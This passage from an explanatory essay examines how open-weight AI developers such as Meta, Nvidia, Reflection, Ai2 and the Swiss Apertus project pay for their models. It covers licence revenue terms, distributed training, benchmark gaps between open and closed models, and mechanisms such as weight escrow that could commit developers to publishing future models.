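The stronger closed model probably made the decision easiest. Muse Spark was the best model Meta had in May, but by October it was two steps behind, so publishing it meant giving away less. Wang said that Meta generally doesn't open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance. That policy is in tension with Zuckerberg's suggestion on a recent podcast, noted by Kitson, that it could be dangerous if competitors keep their most powerful models secret.

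### Charging the companies that host the model

Meta published Muse Spark Open under a new licence with what the company calls "limited commercial terms". People may adapt the model and build it into their own software for free. Products that use it must carry a "Built with Muse Spark Open" label, and the licence prohibits military and critical infrastructure uses. These restrictions mean the model isn't open source by the Open Source Initiative's definition.

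The clause about money applies to companies that host the model and sell access to it. Riley reports that such a company needs a separate agreement with Meta once its gross revenue passes $20 million over 12 months. Lambert puts the threshold at $20 million a month, counted across the company's whole business. The biggest hosts would need an agreement under either threshold, but a smaller host that earns $60 million a year would need one only under Riley's.

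Such clauses have quickly become stricter. Moonshot's July 2025 licence for Kimi K2 also had a threshold of $20 million a month, but a company above it only had to display the model's name (Willison 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). A year later, Moonshot was asking Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30 percent of the revenue from hosting K3, according to a Reuters report cited by Outlook Business. The talks were at an early stage, and the companies had yet to settle how Moonshot could audit the number of tokens they processed.

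A share of this kind goes some way towards solving Larch's problem. Larch, the invented company that only sells access to its model, lost $105 million a year by publishing because hosts offered the same model for $1.10 a unit. Suppose its licence takes 30 percent of their revenue:

- A host that wants to keep $1.10 after paying Larch has to charge about $1.57.
- If demand falls steadily as the price rises, customers buy about 175 million units instead of 200 million.
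- Larch still serves a quarter of them and makes $25 million after running costs.
- The hosts serve the rest and pay Larch about $62 million.

Larch loses $23 million after the costs of training and release. It would break even with a share of about 37 percent. So a hosting fee can make publishing affordable, but Larch would still earn $100 million by keeping the model closed. The fee also fails if many customers run the model themselves or choose a host that ignores the licence.

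Hosts may resist a high revenue share. Wing estimates that they keep 40 to 45 percent of their revenue after the direct cost of running open models. A 30 percent share would take at least two-thirds of what they keep unless they raised their prices.

Meta is in a better position than Larch because it gains from cheaper AI in its own apps as well as from any hosting fees. The first prices also suggest that the open model wasn't taking many sales from Meta's closed ones. MapleHill Labs' *Muse Spark Open API Pricing & Speed* (2026) lists five hosts on the day after release, all charging $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens. Meta charged the same for the newer Muse Spark 1.3, so customers who only wanted cheap access had no reason to choose the open model.

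The hosts may charge identical prices because each owes Meta a similar fee, or they may simply have copied Meta's price for the launch. If competition later pushes the price well below $4.25, the licence is protecting Meta less than it seemed to in October.

Muse Wonder cost $4 for input and $20 for output, about 3.6 times the price of Muse Spark Open for a job that reads nine tokens for every one it writes. Meta now has a product to protect, which it said it didn't have in 2024. It protects it through both its licence and its choice of which model to publish.

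Contracts with hosts also expose a developer to sanctions in a way that free downloads don't. Interconnected sums this up as "With revenue comes regulability." Meta is already under US jurisdiction as an American company, so it loses less independence by signing such contracts than Moonshot does.

Lambert doubts that anyone will enforce the finer points of the new terms. Almost nobody obeyed the similar labelling rule in Llama's licence, no court has tested the new terms, and he expects Meta to pursue only flagrant violations. He objects more to the terms covering the model's outputs, which makes it unclear whether people can safely train other models on those outputs. Zuckerberg had defended learning from anything one can observe two months earlier, but Meta evidently cared more about being free to learn from other companies' models than about letting others learn from its own.

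### Other ways to pay

Nvidia has the simplest commercial reason to release open models, because good free models increase demand for its chips. Wired reported in March 2026, citing a financial filing, that Nvidia planned to spend $26 billion over five years on open-weight models. That is about $5 billion a year for a company with annual sales of more than $200 billion. If Nvidia keeps about 70 cents of each extra dollar of sales, it needs to sell only 3 or 4 percent more to cover the cost.

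Nvidia's Nemotron models are also more open than Meta's, since Nvidia publishes much of its training data and many of its training methods along with the weights. But they are not especially strong. In Meta's benchmark table for Muse Spark Open, Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 27.2 on JobBench, a test of AI agents, against 61.8 for Meta's model. Meta chose the tests, so the true difference may be smaller. Nvidia also has less need than Meta to build the best model. It profits when people run anyone's model on its chips, and its largest customers might not welcome a free Nemotron that competed with their own products.

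Nvidia also backs Reflection AI, which two former DeepMind researchers founded in 2024. Reflection raised $2 billion in October 2025 and said it would publish its weights but keep most of its data and training process private. *Reflection's first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China's GLM-5.2* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the company's chief executive as saying, "The only way to own intelligence is, by definition, if it's open." Zhipu's Li Zixuan made the same argument about American customers, who wouldn't send their data to a Chinese company. Reflection hopes companies and governments will pay for help with a model they control.

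Reflection released the weights of Beam, a model with 501 billion parameters, on 16 October 2026. Deutscher (2026), in *Reflection AI open-sources Beam’s weights, post-training recipes*, reports that Reflection also published its recipes for the later stages of training. This is more than most open-weight developers release. The recipes help people adapt Beam, but not rebuild it from scratch.

Marshall (2026), in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*, explains that Reflection trained Beam to finish a task with fewer tokens, or word fragments. The company doesn't expect to beat Chinese models on price per token. But a job costs 20 cents if a model uses 100,000 tokens at $2 per million, and 30 cents if it uses 300,000 at $1 per million. This efficiency is a sensible way to attract users, but it does less to repay investors, because any host that downloads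 Beam's weights can offer the same saving.

Of the developers that publish their models, Reflection is the most exposed to the commercial pressure that changed OpenAI, because it has no advertising business or chip sales to fund its models. If selling support and custom versions doesn't bring in enough money, its investors will probably ask why it gives away its most expensive product to make.

Ai2 depends on public money and donations. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation promised $75 million and Nvidia $77 million over five years for a project, led by Ai2, to build fully open models for scientists. Ai2 used to describe itself as independent of commercial pressure, but about half the money for this project comes from Nvidia, which benefits when people train models.

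The sum would pay for 55 training runs as expensive as the one for Olmo 3's larger model, if Ai2 had no other costs. It would not pay for many models the size of Muse Spark Open. Ai2 was still releasing models in late November 2026, when it published the small Olmicro models. Its strength is letting researchers see how a model is made, and it would need a much larger budget to do this with frontier models.

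In September 2025, two Swiss public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They published the weights, code, intermediate checkpoints and the means to reconstruct the training data under Apache 2.0. They excluded websites whose owners had opted out of AI crawling, including pages collected before the owners opted out. The wider Swiss AI Initiative began with 20 million Swiss francs and 10 million GPU hours on a public supercomputer.

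Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each word fragment. Apertus's larger model has 70 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion fragments, so it took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a sixth of what Meta used for the largest Llama 3.1 more than a year earlier. Apertus gives Switzerland a model that it can inspect and train in its own languages. It was never close to the frontier, and Lambert's comparison suggests that by October 2026 many Chinese open models were far stronger.

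| Developer | Source of money | Known budget | Largest open model named here | What it published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Advertising and sales of access | No separate figure | Muse Spark Open, 816 billion weights | Weights |
| Nvidia | Chip sales | $26 billion planned over five years | Nemotron 3 Ultra, about 500 billion | Weights, much of the data, training methods |
| Reflection | Investors, including Nvidia | $2 billion raised in October 2025 | Beam, 501 billion | Weights, later training recipes |
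| Ai2 | Public grant, Nvidia, donations | $152 million over five years for one project | Olmo 3, 32 billion | Weights, data, code, logs |
| Apertus | Swiss public money | 20 million francs and 10 million chip hours at the start | Apertus, 70 billion | Weights, code, means to rebuild the data |

Mistral may soon release the weights of another large model, Mistral Large 4. It announced the model, which has about a trillion parameters, in October 2026, but Lambert noted on 17 October that the weights weren't out yet.

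### Training on many owners' computers

A group without a large cluster could in principle train a model on chips that belong to many people, but the chips have to keep exchanging updates to the model. The cables that carry this traffic inside a data centre are thousands of times faster than ordinary internet connections between data centres.

The American start-up Prime Intellect tried to get around this in 2024 with INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights. Each site trained its own copy of the model for 100 steps. The sites then averaged the changes to their copies and resumed training from the result. They also rounded the numbers they sent so that each took up one byte instead of four.

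Sending 10 billion changes of four bytes each takes 320 seconds over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. If the sites did that after every step, they would spend nearly all their time waiting. Rounding the changes cuts the transfer to 80 seconds, and sending them only once every 100 steps cuts the average to 0.8 seconds per step, a 400th of the original.

The method worked across sites on three continents, but the model was small. Training it on a trillion word fragments took about 6 × 10²² operations, and the largest Llama 3.1 model took more than 600 times as many. The copies of the model also diverge between exchanges, and a slow or dishonest participant can spoil the average. These problems get harder to manage as more strangers join.

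Prime Intellect distributed less of the training for its next models. For INTELLECT-2, in May 2025, it started with an open Alibaba model and used contributors' chips for a later training stage, in which the model generates many attempts at a problem and learns from the good ones. Contributors can generate attempts separately, so this stage needs much less communication between machines. For INTELLECT-3, that November, it started with a Zhipu model and trained it on a single cluster of 512 chips. Both were useful open releases, but they depended on weights that Chinese companies had already published.

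Distributed training appeals to people who worry about government control because no single company owns all the computers, but it offers less protection than they might hope. The American chip rule of November 2026 counts data centres together if they are linked and share work. A project that pays its contributors also needs income. The start-up Pluralis, for example, plans to divide a model among participants so that none of them holds the complete weights, and then share the revenue from its use. Ownership would be spread, but the public could not download the model.

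### How far behind open models are

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines the results of many benchmarks into one Intelligence Index. Wing gives its scores for three leading models in July 2026:

| Model | Weights | Score | Points behind the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | 59.9 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 58.9 | 1.0 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 57.1 | 2.8 |

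The best open model had been almost 16 points behind about three months earlier. Artificial Analysis appears to have revised its index since July, so the score of 38 that Lambert gives for Mistral Large 4 in October can't be compared with scores from before the change.

Models with similar index scores can differ widely in particular abilities. K3 had 95 percent of Fable 5's score, but in that month's simulated attack on a company network it got only about 60 percent as far as the best American closed models. Muse Spark Open's results are also uneven. By Meta's figures, it beat every listed competitor, including the Chinese models, on MCP-Atlas, a test of choosing among 220 software tools. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work, it scored 76.4 against K3's 85.

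An index score also doesn't show how many word fragments a model needed to produce its answers, which is the whole basis of Reflection's pitch for Beam. Nor does it cover resistance to misuse, licence terms or unreleased models. Developers can also tune a model for well-known benchmarks, as Meta did with Llama 4.

Epoch AI's estimate that open models trail closed ones by about four months on average, which Mozilla reported, depends heavily on Chinese models. Lambert places Muse Spark Open somewhat above GLM-5.2 and behind GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. American government testers had judged GLM-5.2 about as capable as GPT-5.2, a closed model from December 2025. Muse Spark Open came out ten months after GPT-5.2 and is a little better than GLM-5.2, so the best American open model was probably somewhat less than ten months behind the closed frontier.

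By this rough estimate, which combines two different comparisons, the delay for open models would roughly double if the Chinese companies stopped publishing. It would then depend largely on how soon Meta decided to open its next model. Lambert thinks the October releases had already cut the gap between American and Chinese open models by about half.

### Promises about the next model

None of these developers appears to have a general duty to publish its next model. Meta has kept its promises, but they were narrow. In August it promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, an existing model it was about to replace, and it released them two months later. It made no such promise about Muse Wonder. A company can safely promise to release an older model because it already knows what it will give up by doing so. Nvidia's spending plan and Reflection's founding idea are statements of intent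 that a new budget or a new board could change.

Grants come closer to obliging developers to release their models openly. The National Science Foundation is paying Ai2 to build open models for science, so Ai2 could hardly fulfill the grant's purpose while keeping the results private. The Swiss universities, which also use public money, are in a similar position. But a grant ends with the project it funds, as BigScience's did after BLOOM.

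A commitment to openness could last longer if it were written into a company's charter. In Delaware, where many American companies register, a public benefit corporation names a purpose besides profit, and its directors have to weigh that purpose against the shareholders' interests. Founders could make publishing model weights the purpose. Enforcement would be weak, however, because in general only shareholders with at least 2 percent of the shares can sue the directors for neglecting the purpose, and these investors would often gain from ending openness. Users who lose access to new models cannot sue.

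Giving a project to a foundation protects what already exists. In 2022, Meta moved PyTorch, the programming tool that many laboratories use to train models, to a body under the Linux Foundation. Several companies now share control of it, and Meta can't close it alone. A foundation could hold the rights to a model in the same way, but it would still need money to train the next one.

The most promising precedent is an agreement about Qt, a commercially sold set of tools for building programs with windows and buttons. In 1998 the volunteers behind KDE, a free desktop that depends on Qt, worried that Qt's owner might stop releasing it freely, so they and the company set up a foundation. If the company stops releasing free versions of Qt for more than 12 months, the foundation may publish the latest one under a very permissive licence. The agreement has survived several changes of owner. It discourages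 the owner from closing Qt because competitors would gain the right to use it for free.

An AI developer could sign a similar agreement to deposit the weights of each new model with a trustee, who would publish them a year later unless the developer had already done so. If Heron, the hypothetical laboratory that closed its second model, had signed such an agreement in 2024, Heron 2 would have become public in 2027 even if its investors objected. The developer might be able to bear the cost, because it would keep the profitable first months after release that Dean Ball describes.

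The agreement would have to define "successor" carefully, or a company could give its next model a new name and claim that the promise didn't cover it. It would also need an exception for models that turn out to be dangerous, with somebody other than the developer deciding when it applies. A government could still forbid the trustee to publish. With a year's delay, new releases would continue but would be well behind the frontier, given how fast it was moving in 2026.

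Investors would also pay less for a company that had signed. A developer is therefore most likely to accept such terms when it is new and needs a reputation, or when a government or foundation makes them a condition of funding. No frontier developer appears to have accepted them by December 2026.
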